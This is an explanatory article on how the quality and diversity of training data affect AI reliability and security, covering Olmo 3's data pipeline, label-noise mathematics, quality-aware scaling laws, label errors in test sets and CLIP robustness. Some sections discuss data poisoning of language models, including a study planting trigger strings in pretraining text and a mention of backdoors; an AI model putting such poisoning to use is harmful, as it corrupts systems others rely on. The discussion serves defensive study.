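# How the quality and diversity of training data affect AI reliability and cybersecurity

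## How training data shapes an AI system, and why security is at stake

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns its behaviour, such as text, program code, images and records of network traffic. A training procedure derives the system's rules from these examples, so faults in the examples can become faults in the system. Data quality is how accurate, complete, consistent, current and free of needless repetition the data are for a given use. Data diversity is how fully the data cover the range of cases the system will encounter. Security agencies in several countries now treat both as security matters.

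### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two language models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with about 7 billion parameters and one with about 32 billion. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. For a text of T tokens the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

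L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over every position. If the next word is "Tallinn" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, that position adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. After each batch of text the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The smaller Olmo 3 model went through 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, which comes to some 1.4 million rounds of adjustment.

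The formula does not account for whether the text is true. Suppose a sentence about the capital of Estonia occurs 100 times in the data, ending in "Tallinn" 95 times and in "Tartu" five times. The average loss is lowest when the model gives these endings probabilities of exactly 0.95 and 0.05. A model trained this way comes to match the frequencies in its data, including the frequency of mistakes.

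A low loss on the training examples can also mean that a model has memorised them. Developers therefore test on data that they kept out of training. Ettinger and colleagues used 43 sets of test tasks and kept four more out of their design decisions, because a team that keeps adjusting its methods to the same tests ends up fitting those tests. They also searched their training data for test questions, since a model trained on the questions can score well from memory.

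### One web page on its way into a model

Many developers release only a model's finished parameters. Ettinger and colleagues also published the data and code for every stage, so a reader can follow a single page through the whole process. An invented example of such a page is a small company's guide to setting up a home router, which is clearly written but wrongly advises leaving the factory password unchanged.

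The page is first collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that downloads a large sample of the public web about once a month and gives the archive away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks; about 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The companies that train models on this archive include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which relays a November 2025 investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic. Reisner's main charge was that the archive holds paywalled articles. Common Crawl replied that his article contained several false and misleading claims, including that the organisation had lied to publishers.

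Olmo 3's developers used 104 of these crawls, from 2013 to the end of 2024. A program first strips away each page's layout code and keeps the text. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, common spam phrases, and anything that a language detector does not recognise as English. The router guide passes all of these rules, none of which checks whether advice is sound.

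Next the developers remove copies, which are common because the crawler revisits sites and websites copy each other. To find exact copies, they compute a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that matches only when the texts are the same. For near-copies they use the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of phrases in two documents. Two versions of the guide that share 95 phrases and each have five of their own score 95/105, or about 0.90. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so developers use MinHash to condense each document into a small signature and find likely matches quickly. From each cluster of near-copies, the Olmo team kept the version with the latest crawl date. A last pass cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, such as menus and footers, but leaves at least one instance of each.

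| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After the simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion |

The final cut in the table depends on topic and quality. One small model sorts the pages into 24 topics and another gives each page a quality score. The Olmo team trained the scorer to distinguish examples of good text, mainly answers to instructions, conversations with chatbots and forum explanations, from a sample of ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples, so a fluent guide with one dangerous sentence can score well. The team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics to find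 the mixture that gave the best results, which greatly increased the share of science and software pages. It repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training set and removed low-scoring ones.

About one in eighty of the extracted documents contributed to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, and academic papers, program code, mathematical pages and encyclopaedias supplied the rest. Other developers filter their data in similar ways. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing exact and near duplicates and using an in-house classifier to rate text as low, medium or high quality.

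In pretraining, the guide becomes a few hundred or a few thousand next-token predictions among trillions, and each changes the parameters very slightly. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another that taught it to handle long documents. Post-training followed, in stages that use smaller, chosen datasets to turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Ettinger and colleagues used three methods in turn. They first trained the model on prompts paired with good answers. Next they gave it pairs of a better and a worse answer and raised the probability of the better one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and the training program rewarded the good ones, where possible by an automatic check such as running the code. For the 32-billion-parameter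 model, post-training took about nine days out of 56. Post-training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, so what the model learned from the router guide may weaken or may remain.

### Reliability and security

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly under the conditions of its use. It does not assume an attacker, as security does. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training chapter hosted on the European Union's code platform, defines cybersecurity as the protection of computer systems against deliberate interference by outsiders. Reliability and security overlap in integrity, the principle that information should not be altered, either maliciously or accidentally. In the chapter's example, a hacker slips mislabelled medical exams into a hospital's database, and a diagnostic model trained on them clears patients who are ill. A tired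 clerk could mislabel the same exams by accident, with the same loss of integrity and the same resulting model.

Flaws in training data show up once the model is in use. For example, a program might watch a company's network and raise an alarm when files that should stay inside leave it. If whoever prepared its training data labelled every large transfer at night as a routine backup, the program might catch 990 of 1,000 improper transfers in a test and miss ten, all of which happened at night.

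As long as improper transfers come from careless staff and badly configured machines, the program misses one in a hundred, which its owner may find acceptable. A thief who discovers the pattern will move files only at night, and the program will miss every one. In general the overall miss rate is

miss rate = Σ (share of cases of kind k) × (miss rate for kind k)

and reliability testing takes the shares as ordinary use supplies them. An attacker chooses the shares, and can put all the weight on the kind of case with the highest miss rate. The European training chapter puts the attacker's advantage in similar terms: one successful exploit is enough, while a defender has to cover every weakness.

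### The claim in five premises

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025), the fullest official statement of the claim that flawed data endanger security. It wrote the document with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies reason that models learn their decision logic from data, so "an attacker who can manipulate the data ..." of a system. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA recommended the document to defence companies, federal agencies and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

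In its 2026 report, Estonia's foreign intelligence service counts faulty training among the most significant risks in developing large language models (*What Should We Know About AI Risks?*). Its example is Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that began to produce racist and sexist replies within 24 hours of contact with malicious users. The service recommends diverse, representative data, checked for quality and provenance (the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since).

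Neither of these guidance documents sets the argument out step by step. The claim that poor or tampered data can endanger computer networks on a large scale depends on five premises.

1. **Errors in data make models less reliable.** The NSA and its partners include ordinary mistakes here as well as sabotage. Unintended duplicates, they warn, can tie a model too closely to the repeated examples and make it worse on new ones. How much this matters depends on how many errors a model can absorb before its answers suffer, and on whether the errors are scattered or all point the same way.

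2. **Gaps in data cause failures that average scores hide.** The network monitor above scored 99 percent and was blind at night. The NSA and its partners recommend data that represent the whole range of relevant cases, a search for rare cases that make a model malfunction, and separate sets for training, development and evaluation. Separation alone does not expose a gap, however, if all three sets come from a collection that lacks the same cases.

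3. **Outsiders can plant data that changes a model's behaviour.** The name for this is data poisoning: deliberately adding or changing training data so as to alter the resulting model. Anyone can put up a web page. For the premise to hold, planted text must also get through filters of the kind that the Olmo team used, in sufficient quantity, and its effect must outlast post-training.

4. **AI systems now guard networks, write software and run commands, so their faults become security faults.** Among the NSA's examples is an antivirus product whose machine-learning component fails to recognise a new type of malicious software. Olmo 3 shows how general-purpose models acquire such roles: its pretraining included 409 billion tokens of code from the hosting site GitHub, and its post-training covered function calling, in which the model issues requests that other software carries out. The Estonian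 service advises organisations to restrict a model's access to sensitive cyber infrastructure. If models only produced text for people to read, bad data would harm a network only when someone acted on that text.

5. **Shared data can make many systems fail together.** Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a fault. Common Crawl is one possible source of it, given the number of developers who draw on the archive. Models also inherit from each other. The NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise both the models trained on it and any further models that use those as a foundation, and the second training stage of Olmo 3 included some 1.9 billion tokens of reasoning text generated by QwQ, another developer's model. The words "on a large scale" in the claim depend on this premise, since separate faults in separate products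 would give an attacker one target at a time.

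## Data quality: what errors in the data do to a model

A model can tolerate many scattered errors in its training data, though it needs more data to do so. A much smaller number of errors can teach it a false rule if they all point the same way.

### Six dimensions and a use

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) lists six dimensions on which information systems specialists usually judge data. The table applies them to an invented example, a security firm's list of web addresses used for phishing (fraudulent pages that collect passwords).

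| Dimension | Requirement | A fault in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Entries match the facts | A bank's real login page carries the label "phishing" |
| Completeness | No relevant cases are missing | The list has only English-language pages |
| Consistency | Entries agree with each other | One address is "phishing" in one file and "harmless" in another |
| Timeliness | Entries are current enough | A florist now owns an address that criminals gave up |
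| Uniqueness | Each item appears once | The same page appears 4,000 times |
| Validity | Entries have the required form | A date field contains "last Tuesday" |

Completeness overlaps with data diversity, which the next section takes up.

Whether a dataset meets these requirements depends on its use. Suppose the firm's list holds every phishing address that customers reported between 2021 and 2023, and that an analyst has confirmed each one and deleted the repeats. The list would serve a researcher who studies how criminals imitate bank names very well. But a company that blocked every address on it today would also block legitimate sites, because addresses change owners. Nor could an insurer use it to learn which frauds reach the most people, because deleting the repeats removed the record of how often each address was reported.

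### The price of random errors

Suppose that someone labels D examples with one of two answers, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and that each label has a chance η of coming out wrong, whatever the example looks like. If the true answer is y, the average recorded label is

(1 − η)·y + η·(−y) = (1 − 2η)·y

The errors weaken the signal by a factor of 1 − 2η, but the individual labels still scatter as much as before. To recover y, a learner has to divide by 1 − 2η, and this division enlarges the scatter too. The variance, which is the square of the typical scatter, grows by 1/(1 − 2η)². Averaging over D examples divides the variance by D, so the noisy data give about the same precision as a smaller, clean set of size

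D_eff ≈ D(1 − 2η)²

When 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a dataset's effective sample size falls to 64 percent of its actual size. It falls to 36 percent when 20 percent are wrong, 4 percent when 40 percent are wrong, and zero when 50 percent are wrong, because the labels are then no better than coin tosses. Below 50 percent, a team can make up for the loss by collecting more data of the same kind. It needs about 1.6 times as much data in total at 10 percent errors, 2.8 times at 20 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

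Subramanyam and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of loss functions and trace it to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. The result describes how guarantees on a model's error scale with the data, so a single training run may do better or worse. It also requires that the errors be unrelated to the content of the examples.

### Five percent scattered, five percent in one place

The result changes completely without that last requirement. Suppose again that a program monitors a company's network for improper file transfers. It learns from 100,000 labelled transfers, 5,000 of which are labelled wrongly.

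If the labelling errors are random, about 95 of every 100 improper transfers of each kind still have the right label. Training moves the model's estimate of the probability that such a transfer is improper towards the frequency in the data, here 0.95. If the program raises an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, it raises one for every improper transfer. The errors make the model's estimates somewhat less precise, as if the company had about 81,000 correctly labelled examples instead of 100,000.

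Now suppose the labeller worked without a slip but, as in the earlier example, mistook night transfers for routine backups, so that all 5,000 improper transfers between two and four in the morning carry the wrong label. The model learns the mistake, and the formula for the average label shows why nothing averages out. With η = 1 the average is −y, a signal of full strength that points the wrong way. More data from the same labeller would only make the model more certain. Statisticians express the difference as

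expected squared error = bias² + variance

where variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D and bias, the part that comes from systematic error, stays where it is.

Even random errors average out only when the data contains enough examples of the same circumstance. If 5 percent of labels are wrong at random, a circumstance that occurs once has a 5 percent chance of being mislabelled. With three examples, the chance that at least two are wrong falls to 0.7 percent. A large model may also memorise individual wrong labels. Even if a language model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, it will still reproduce the 5 percent error about one time in twenty if it picks its words in proportion to their probabilities.

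Labelling mistakes often have a cause that tends to recur in the same circumstances, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty script. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much they harm a model. The error rate within each set of circumstances matters more, but it is harder to measure.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

For language models, researchers summarise the effect of data in scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Subramanyam and colleagues took a widely used law, known as the Chinchilla law, and added a quality term:

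L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Q is the quality of the data, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means clean data. The other constants come from experiments. Raising either Q or D shrinks the middle term, so a team can compensate for lower-quality data by using more of it, or for less data by using better data.

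To fit the law, the researchers trained 63 small models on each of two tasks, with three runs for every combination of three data sizes and seven corruption levels. For language modelling, they used web text and corrupted passages by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. They defined Q as the share of passages left intact, so at Q = 0.5 about a quarter of all tokens were random. The average losses on clean test text were as follows.

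| Training tokens | Q = 1 | Q = 0.75 | Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.54 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.67 |

Training on ten billion tokens with half the passages corrupted gave a lower loss than training on one billion clean tokens. The second task was English-to-German translation, with padding replacing half the tokens in each corrupted sentence pair. Corruption also raised the loss on this task.

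The exponent γ needs care, because the paper uses the letter for two quantities. In most of the derivation it describes how the effective amount of data shrinks with quality. Call that exponent k, so that D_eff = D·Q^k. Putting D_eff into the middle term of the law gives

B/(D·Q^k)^β = B/(D^β Q^(βk))

and the γ in the law is therefore β times k. The fitted values of γ were 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues compare these numbers with theoretical values of 1 or more and conclude that models withstand corruption much better than theory predicts. The theoretical values, however, are values of k. Dividing each fitted γ by its β gives a k of about 1.0 for language modelling and 0.7 for translation.

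On that reading, training on the spoiled passages in the language task was about as useful as discarding them. In the translation task, a dataset with half its pairs spoiled was worth about 62 percent of a clean one, so the spoiled pairs still had some value. The researchers suggest that natural language is redundant enough for a damaged sentence to keep useful context, and that padding misleads a model less than random words do. Their theoretical benchmark for wrong labels is also imprecise, because it approximates the factor (1 − 2η)² as Q². At 10 percent errors, this gives 0.81 instead of the exact value of 0.64.

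All the models had eight layers, and each task used a single model size, so the experiments test the part of the law that concerns D and Q but not N. The noise was random by design, and the law does not cover data that repeats the same false statement many times.

### How damage grows with the share of corrupted text

A developer whose data is mostly clean needs to know whether the remaining 1 percent of bad text matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this question in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, using five models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They scattered artificial chat exchanges through ordinary web text, each containing a fixed string of unusual characters followed by a reply in random characters or in French. For every model trained on the corrupted text, they trained another on clean text with the same design, token count and schedule,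 then compared the two on clean text.

Planting such text is data poisoning, but the researchers measured only the model's general quality, not whether the string triggered a hidden behaviour. Such backdoors are different because the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Their measure was the relative rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For small changes this is nearly the same as the rise in the loss itself. It followed an approximate power law,

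rise ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens. If a is 2, reducing the share from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the damage a hundredfold, and the last 1 percent hardly matters. If a is 1, the damage falls only tenfold. As a approaches 0, even a trace does almost as much harm as a large dose.

Standard theory predicts a = 2. Take a model with one parameter θ, whose clean loss is a bowl with its lowest point at θ₀ and a height of ½h(θ − θ₀)² above that point. Corrupted text pulls the parameter sideways with a force εg. The parameter comes to rest where the slope of the bowl balances the pull, at a distance of εg/h from the bottom, and there the clean loss has risen by

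½h·(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small shift in the parameters barely raises it. This is why the added loss grows with the square of ε, the share of erroneous data. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of parameters, as long as the loss changes smoothly with ε and training ends at a true minimum.

Their fitted exponents behaved differently. Early in training, a was close to 1. As training continued, it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. An exponent of 1 is easy to explain, since training usually stops before reaching the minimum of the loss, and on a slope a small sideways step raises the loss in proportion to the step's length.

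The researchers explain values of a between 1 and 2 by the many directions in which a language model's loss is almost flat. Training finishes quickly along the steep directions but never finishes along the flat ones. Longer training reduces the unfinished part in proportion to T^(−b), where T is training time, but it also gives the corrupted text more time to push the parameters along the flat directions, in proportion to T^c. Where the two effects balance, a = 2b/(b + c), and a returns to 2 only if the unfinished part vanishes faster than any power of T. The researchers attribute the small models' falling exponents to a greater mismatch between the minimum for the training data and the minimum for the test text.

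The mathematics is exact for a simplified regression problem. The researchers present its application to language models as a hypothesis, which also assumes that their training runs ended near the point of balance.

The losses in the table above provide a rough check using a different kind of corruption. When Subramanyam's team raised the share of spoiled passages from 10 to 50 percent, the damage grew about fivefold with 100 million training tokens, eightfold with one billion and tenfold with ten billion. Damage proportional to the share would have grown fivefold, and damage proportional to its square would have grown 25-fold. In these experiments, then, small amounts of corruption did more damage than the smooth theory predicts.

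### Training on shallow text

Much of the poor text on the web is fluent but shallow, unlike the artificial fault of random characters. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect of such shallow text on four finished models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, then briefly trained it on instructions.

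They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by content. The engagement definition counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the content definition, another language model separated clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar posts from higher-quality ones. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on difficult school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning. The model scored 77.2 before the extra training.

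| Share of junk | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk by engagement | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Junk by content | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |

When junk was defined by engagement, performance declined steadily as the share of junk in the training data rose. When it was defined by content, performance barely declined until all the data was junk, and making one-fifth of the data better posts was enough to prevent the loss. This complicates the simple view that a model gets worse as data quality falls, because the content definition is closer to the usual meaning of quality. Part of the difference may come from sorting errors, since the language model's labels matched those of three graduate students in only 76 percent of cases.

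After training on a million tokens of junk data, made up of very short, popular posts, the model gave no reasoning before its answer in 84 percent of the questions it got wrong. The evidence suggests that this was more than a habit of brevity learned from short posts. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points between junk and control, compared with 10 points for length alone. Even after a tenfold increase in instruction training, the model remained 17.3 points below its original level.

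Further training on tweets raised the model's risk score on a test of compliance with harmful requests, and control posts raised it almost as much as junk did. The score was 61.4 at the start. When posts were sorted into junk and control by their content, it rose to 83.8 after training on the control posts and to 84.4 after training on the junk.

Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and limit its conclusions to Twitter/X. They also trained the models on concentrated junk after pretraining, whereas a pretraining run mixes such posts into trillions of other tokens. The experiment is therefore better evidence about careless updates to a finished model than about junk in pretraining.

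### How far large models tolerate noise

Good evidence supports the view that large models tolerate noise. In the language experiments, models trained on ten times as much half-corrupted text did better than models trained on clean text, and a small portion of better posts cancelled the effect of clickbait. Subramanyam and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that moderate noise in translation data raised the loss without changing the rate at which more data reduced it. A developer with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer a larger collection with some random errors to a small, error-free one.

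The evidence that size itself protects a model is weaker. Halder and colleagues' larger models had higher values of both a and C at the end of the planned training. A higher a makes small shares of corrupted data less harmful, but a higher C makes large shares more harmful. Their largest model had 1.29 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems.

Most of this evidence also concerns random faults and average loss. The network monitor that missed every improper transfer between two and four in the morning still classified 95 percent of all transfers correctly, and making it larger would not have corrected the labels.

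### When the test is wrong

Test sets contain wrong labels too. If a share η of the labels in a two-answer test is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of p will appear to have an accuracy of

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

If 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent. Random errors shrink the differences between models' scores but on average do not change their ranking.

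Systematic labelling errors can make the worse model score higher in testing. Suppose the company tests each of its two network monitors on new transfers whose labels contain the same kind of errors as its training data. The monitor trained on scattered errors classifies every transfer correctly but scores 95 percent, because one label in twenty is wrong. The other monitor has learned the labeller's mistake, so it matches every label and scores 100 percent. A buyer who compared the scores would choose the second monitor, which misses malicious transfers for two hours every night.

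Label errors are common in widely used test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten such sets of images, text and audio, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paying people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. On the images whose labels they corrected, some smaller models did better than larger ones, which had reproduced more of the systematic labeling errors.

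Label errors in a test distort its results more as models improve. Suppose a two-answer test of 10,000 cases has 3.3 percent of its labels wrong, and a model is truly wrong in 1 percent of cases. The test will record about 423 failures, and in about 327 of them the model is right and the label is wrong. If the developers then halve the model's true error rate, the recorded failures fall only to about 377, so an improvement that matters a great deal to users looks small in the score.

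Tests of programming ability have a similar weakness. Their answer key is usually a set of automatic checks that run the model's code. These checks can fail correct programs by requiring a detail the task never mentioned, or pass faulty ones by trying too few inputs. The same kind of check also serves as a reward in post-training, as it did for Olmo 3. Errors in the checks then affect the model itself as well as its measured ability, because each time a check passes a bad program, training makes similar programs more likely.

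## Data diversity: failures on cases the data does not cover

A model can fail even when every label in its training data is correct, because the data may include no examples of a case the model later encounters. For example, if the network monitor's training records were all accurate but came only from office hours, it would have learned nothing about transfers at night.

### Diversity, size, balance and representativeness

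A larger dataset is not always more diverse. Adding a million more daytime transfers would double the monitor's data without filling the gap. Balance is how evenly the examples are spread across the different kinds of case. Representative data contain each kind as often as it occurs in use. If 2 percent of a company's transfers happen at night, a representative sample of 1,000 has about 20 night transfers, perhaps too few to learn from. A balanced sample of the same size has 500, and a model trained on it would overestimate how common night transfers are.

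*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) splits diversity into balance, variety and disparity, three components taken from Stirling (2007). Variety is the number of categories in the data, and disparity is how much the categories differ from each other. Phishing pages that imitate ten banks have the same variety as pages that imitate ten kinds of organisation, such as a bank, a tax office and a parcel service, but less disparity.

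### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a single number for the diversity of a collection. The user first chooses a similarity function, which gives 1 for two items that are alike and 0 for two that have nothing in common. Applying it to every pair among n items produces a square table of numbers, the similarity matrix. Dividing the matrix by n and computing its eigenvalues λᵢ gives n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. They behave like the shares of independent kinds of item in the collection. The score is

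VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where a term with λᵢ = 0 counts as zero.

| Four items | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All distinct | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

For the two pairs, the sum in the exponent is ln 2, and exp(ln 2) = 2. The score is an effective number of different items, and ecologists count species in the same way. Duplicating every item leaves the score unchanged. The score falls when some kinds of item are more common than others, so a collection of 90 identical items and 10 identical items of another kind scores only 1.38.

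The score depends heavily on the similarity function. A function that compares topics will not detect a lack of dialects. The score also does not reflect what the data are for, so 10,000 pages of gibberish with nothing in common would score 10,000. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures, including the Vendi score. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. With sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation (1 for a perfect order) was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. No measure responded to one component alone, so a single diversity score does not show whether the data cover many kinds of case or a few kinds in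 even shares. The most common measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it.

### The average and the worst group

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases that a system meets in use. Its effect can be large even if the model handles most cases well. Suppose a model is right on 98 percent of common cases, which make up 95 percent of the test, and on 40 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

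0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

A buyer sees a model that is right 95.1 percent of the time. If the rare kind of case grows to half of all cases, accuracy drops to 69 percent, although the model has not changed. If an attacker sends only the rare kind, accuracy drops to 40 percent.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of cases, here 40 percent. Comparing models by this measure instead of by average accuracy can change which one is the better choice. A second model that gets 95 percent of the common cases and 85 percent of the rare ones right averages 94.5 percent, slightly less than the first model, but its worst-group accuracy is 45 points higher. That makes it the safer choice for a system that faces an attacker.

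Ordinary training favours the first model because the loss is an average over examples, so a gain of 19 points on the rare cases counts only as much as a gain of one point on the common ones. Performance on the worst group is also hard to measure. A test of 1,000 cases contains only 50 rare ones, which gives the 40 percent figure a standard error of about seven points. Someone must also define the groups beforehand, and failures on a group that nobody thought of remain hidden in the average.

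### Shortcuts

Narrow data can also teach a model the wrong rule for cases it seems to handle. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. If every improper transfer in the monitor's data went to a foreign address, the rule "raise an alarm for foreign addresses" would fit every example, and so would a sound rule based on the contents of the files. The two rules would then have the same training loss. Adding a few improper transfers to domestic addresses would distinguish them, which is one way diversity improves a model.

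*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) demonstrates this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models had to find an earlier occurrence of a trigger token and copy the token after it. They could either search for the trigger, using a mechanism called an induction head, or memorise where the answer usually stood. The trigger's position depended on a length that the researchers varied between 3 and 15. As they widened the range, accuracy on arrangements outside the training data tended to rise. Some models trained on a narrow range kept copying from the usual position wherever the trigger stood.

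### What made CLIP robust

The best-known evidence that coverage matters in large models concerns CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. Most earlier models were about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the test set of the object-recognition dataset ImageNet, than on the original test set. CLIP's accuracy fell by about six points.

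Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked what had caused the improvement. They used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach at the same original accuracy. If ordinary models that score 75 percent on the original test score 63 percent on the shifted one, a model that scores 75 and 69 percent has an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline prevents a model from looking robust only because it is more accurate overall.

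Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and CLIP's loss function. Earlier work had ruled out size by showing that discarding training images at random lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of language in training, they recovered the original text from the photo site Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels, and found no difference in robustness.

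Fang and colleagues then used a different collection of 14.8 million Flickr photographs. They trained one model on the images alone, then on the 11 percent whose text contained a single class name. It reached 35.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on the full text, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or the loss function did not produce CLIP's robustness. That left the distribution of the training data, which they describe as more diverse, as the remaining explanation. But the experiments compared whole collections, so they did not establish which property of the data was responsible.

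Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later found that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from having seen them in training (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They estimated that at least 7.9 percent of a web collection of 200 million images, or about 16 million, were drawings, paintings and similar renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did markedly worse on renditions.

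Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of general diversity and direct coverage in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size and tested them all on the same sketches.

| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
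| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety in other styles closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point gap between the first and last rows. Closing the rest required examples of the case itself. Variety did not help with very quick, rough drawings, which had too little in common with the other styles.

Partial coverage could even lower accuracy. When the researchers added sketches of some objects to the diverse data and tested the model on sketches of other objects, accuracy fell from 30.1 to 28.1 percent. They suspected the model had learned that every sketch shows one of the objects it had already seen as a sketch. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9 percent.

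*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) distinguishes the coverage of a language model's training data from its size. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes its own answers, and a stronger teacher model guides it at each step. Each unfinished answer is a state from which the student must learn to continue. Training on a single query took the student through 71.5 percent of the reference set of states. Training on 16 queries with different meanings took it through 98.9 percent, and its accuracy matched that of training on the full dataset. A small dataset can therefore be enough if it leads the model through nearly all the states that matter.

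### When another source makes a model less robust

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that adding every available data source is not always best. They trained CLIP models on six image collections and tested each model on several kinds of shift. No collection gave the best results on all of them. A commercial photo library was best for sketches, and photographs from Reddit were best for objects in unusual positions.

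The researchers then mixed two collections, taking 7.5 million images from each. The resulting model had lower effective robustness than a model trained on 15 million images from the better source alone, but higher than one trained on 15 million from the other source. Using all 30 million images also gave a value between the two. As the researchers changed the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's value to the other's.

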